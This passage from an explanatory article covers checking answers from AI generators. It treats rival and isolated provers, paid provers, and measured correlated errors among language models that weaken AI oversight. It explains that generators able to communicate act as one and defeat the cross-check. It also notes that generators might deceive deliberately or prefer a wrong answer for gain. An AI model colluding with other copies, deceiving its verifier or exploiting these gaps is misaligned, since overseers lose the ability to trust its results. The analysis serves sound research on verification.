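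Kol and Raz give more efficient games for computations that a circuit can describe. Let s be the number of gates in the circuit and d its depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent gates. With r rounds, the parties exchange about d^(1/r) bits, multiplied by a fixed power of log s. For a depth of 10,000, d^(1/r) is 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four. The single-prover protocol they use for comparison needs d rounds and d bits, up to similar logarithmic factors. Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could send the same computation to two competing cloud companies and rely on the result if at least one is reliable.

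None of this helps if both generators report the same wrong total, because then there is no dispute to referee.

### Generators that cannot communicate

Two generators can be useful even if both answer dishonestly in support of the same false claim. They may agree on any strategy beforehand, but the verifier has to keep them from communicating while it questions them.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a simple cross-check in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. The verifier puts all its questions to the first generator, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second. The second generator sees only that question, so its reply can't depend on the others, and its possible replies form a fixed table with one answer to each question. If the first generator departs from this table even once in 100 answers, the verifier detects it with a probability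 of at least 1 per cent. After 2,000 repetitions, the chance of detecting nothing is less than one in 500 million.

A single generator can adapt each answer to the questions it has already received. The cross-check prevents this, so the verifier can treat the first generator's answers as entries in a certificate that was fixed in advance. The certificate can be exponentially long, but its entries are values of a polynomial, as in the sum-check protocol, so the verifier can expose a false certificate by reading only a few random entries. The verifier also runs a test to confirm that the entries come from such a polynomial.

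Babai and colleagues proved that two isolated provers can convince a verifier of exactly the true claims in NEXP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that can be checked in exponential time. In principle, a verifier could therefore accept a lower bound whose proof log has 2ⁿ lines, though somebody would still have to produce the log. NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so two isolated provers can certify more than a short written certificate can. For a single prover, the same advantage is only conjectured.

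If the two generators can communicate during the questioning, one can tell the other what the verifier has asked. They then act as a single generator, and the verifier can again confirm only claims in PSPACE. Even the timing of messages could carry information, so Babai and colleagues suggest fixing the schedule in advance. ResCertify, the interactive checker for resolution proofs, also depends on the generators being unable to communicate. The two generators can be copies of the same AI model on separate machines, because the guarantee does not require them to make different errors.

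### Paying for correct answers

In 2012 Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed rational proofs, in which the verifier pays the generator and assumes only that the generator maximizes its expected payment. This can make a generator willing to reveal a better answer. Suppose the verifier pays 1 for a better answer that passes the check, charges 1 for one that fails, and pays ½ for the statement that no better answer exists. A generator that knows the truth then earns the most by presenting a better answer if there is one and stating that none exists otherwise.

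But a generator may have to search to find out whether a better answer exists, and searching costs money. If it estimates that a search has a 2 per cent chance of finding a better answer, searching raises its expected payment by only 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. If the computing time costs more than that, the generator earns more by claiming, without searching, that no better answer exists. The verifier can safely offer a larger reward for a better answer because it pays only after checking. However, payment does not make a generator more capable, and it fails as an incentive if the generator has more to gain elsewhere from a wrong answer, for instance by getting a worse program into use.

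*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extends the idea to a team of isolated provers who share one payment. The payments in the example already show much of what such a team can do. If an interactive proof with two isolated provers replaces the simple check, the verifier can learn the answer to any question in NEXP, whether it is "yes" or "no", and the team loses at least a constant amount for a wrong answer. Without payments, isolated provers can in general establish only the "yes" answers, assuming that NEXP differs from its mirror image coNEXP, as most complexity theorists believe.

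For harder questions, Chen and colleagues allow the loss for a wrong answer to shrink as the question gets longer. For a question of length n, it can be 1/2ⁿ of the payment or less. With n = 100 and a payment of a million dollars, that fraction is less than 10⁻²⁴ dollars. The theory assumes that the provers act to avoid even such a small loss, which no real generator would.

| Generators | What the verifier relies on | Where it can confirm every "yes" |
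|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, one round | One of them is honest | PSPACE |
| Two rivals, many rounds | One of them is honest | EXP |
| Two that cooperate | They cannot communicate | NEXP |
| One that is paid | It maximizes its payment | PSPACE |
| Two that share a payment | They cannot communicate and they maximize the payment | NEXP, coNEXP and more |

### Misses with a common cause

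The provers in these theorems have unlimited computing power, so they never overlook a better answer, as real generators sometimes do. Suppose a better answer exists and each of five generators has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. The failure of all five to find a better answer would then be strong evidence that none exists.

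Now suppose that a third of each generator's misses have a cause that affects all five. For example, they may all have learned from the same published code to search only for programs without jumps, so none of them finds the shortest program when it needs one. With probability 0.1, the common cause is present and all five miss the cheaper answer. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability 2/9, which keeps the overall rate for each generator at 0.3. The probability that all five miss it is now

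0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)⁵ ≈ 0.1005,

or about 10 per cent. This is some forty times as high as with independent misses. Adding more generators hardly helps, because even a thousand of them would all miss the answer whenever the common cause is present.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. It is hard to detect by comparing generators two at a time. If two generators miss answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then the probability that both miss is

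p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show for pairs of AI models that judge the same claims. In the example with the common cause, ρ is only about 0.26, and two given generators both miss the answer 14 per cent of the time instead of 9. This modest difference conceals a fortyfold increase for all five.

The failure rates of individual generators and pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this as a general theorem, but an example with three generators and four problems is enough to show it. In the first case, all three fail on problem 1, and a different one fails on each of the other problems. In the second case, none fails on problem 1, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, each generator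 fails on two problems and each pair fails together on one, exactly as often as if their failures were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of the problems in the first case and on none in the second.

### How often AI models fail together

Measurements show that AI models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On a second set, in which most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

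In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accurate models agreeing more often. They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. In one example, a large Qwen model rated 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version with known answers, by 51 per cent to 41. A verifier who uses an AI model to judge something no checker can decide, such as whether a formal statement describes the intended problem, risks the same bias.

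These two studies measure whether models choose the same wrong answer. For optimality claims, it matters more whether they all fail, since five generators can miss the shortest route by returning five different longer ones. Chen measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. Two estimates based on pairwise correlations had predicted only 2.1 and 2.3 per cent. The gap between the estimates and the measured rate grew with the number of models, as one would expect if the failures had a common cause. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed on the same five, or 7.9 per cent. Both rates are rough because they rest on few cases.

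Shared failures also limit methods that choose among the models' answers. If all the models are wrong on a fraction β of the questions, no vote or other method of selecting one of their answers can be right on more than a fraction 1 − β of them. On the mathematics problems, this limit was 94.8 per cent, while the best single model scored 83.6 per cent. A verifier who can check answers reaches the limit by keeping one that passes.

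A verifier who can't check answers might take a majority vote among several models, but the vote can be less accurate than the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The best model answered 90.5 per cent correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right. In Chen's tests, a majority vote among three models also tended to do worse than the best of the three, by an average of 10 percentage points on the harder test and 2 on the easier one.

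At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because each question had four options, and 15 models guessing independently at random would include at least one correct answer 98.7 per cent of the time. Chen's tests on 79 science questions also show that guessing can conceal shared failures. Nearly every question was answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form, but every model failed the same ten when they had to write their own answers.

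Generators can fail together because the question itself is flawed. Several of the legal questions that nearly every model missed referred to a document the models had not received, and one contained an error in an answer option. Similarly, if a formal statement leaves out valid answers, every generator that works from it will miss them.

A verifier can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and asked models about each separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. Depending on the data, this exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. A verifier could likewise ask each generator whether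 its answer is optimal and, separately, whether a better one exists. The test can't expose generators that consistently give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing generators that differ

Since generators can share errors, a verifier should look for ones that fail on different problems. Choosing them from different developers is not enough. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent under a second method of reading the models' judgements.

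The formula for two generators shows why the gain is small. If each misses 30 per cent of better answers, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both miss from 16.6 to 14.5 per cent. Leaving ρ at 0.36 but reducing each generator's miss rate to 25 per cent lowers the joint rate more, to 13.0 per cent. Adding a less accurate generator with different errors may therefore do more harm than good, at least if the verifier relies on agreement or votes. If the verifier checks the answers, an additional generator can only help.

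Mixing different generators helps when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best model. The mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average and was ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On a second test, its advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been chance.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose such a group without knowing which questions each model gets wrong. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. Answers that share a lot of structure compress well together. After correcting for length and for how often each character occurs,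 they used the result to measure how differently two models write.

Models that differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models, which gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal ability. The number of questions that all five members got wrong was also lower, by 0.39 per 100. The improvement is modest, and the tests used questions with known answers rather than searches for better programs or routes. For such searches, a verifier might do better to choose generators that use different search methods or allow different kinds of answer, as Neri did by considering jumps and tables.

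Diversity also protects less against deliberate deception than against ordinary mistakes. For example, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two separately built checkers.
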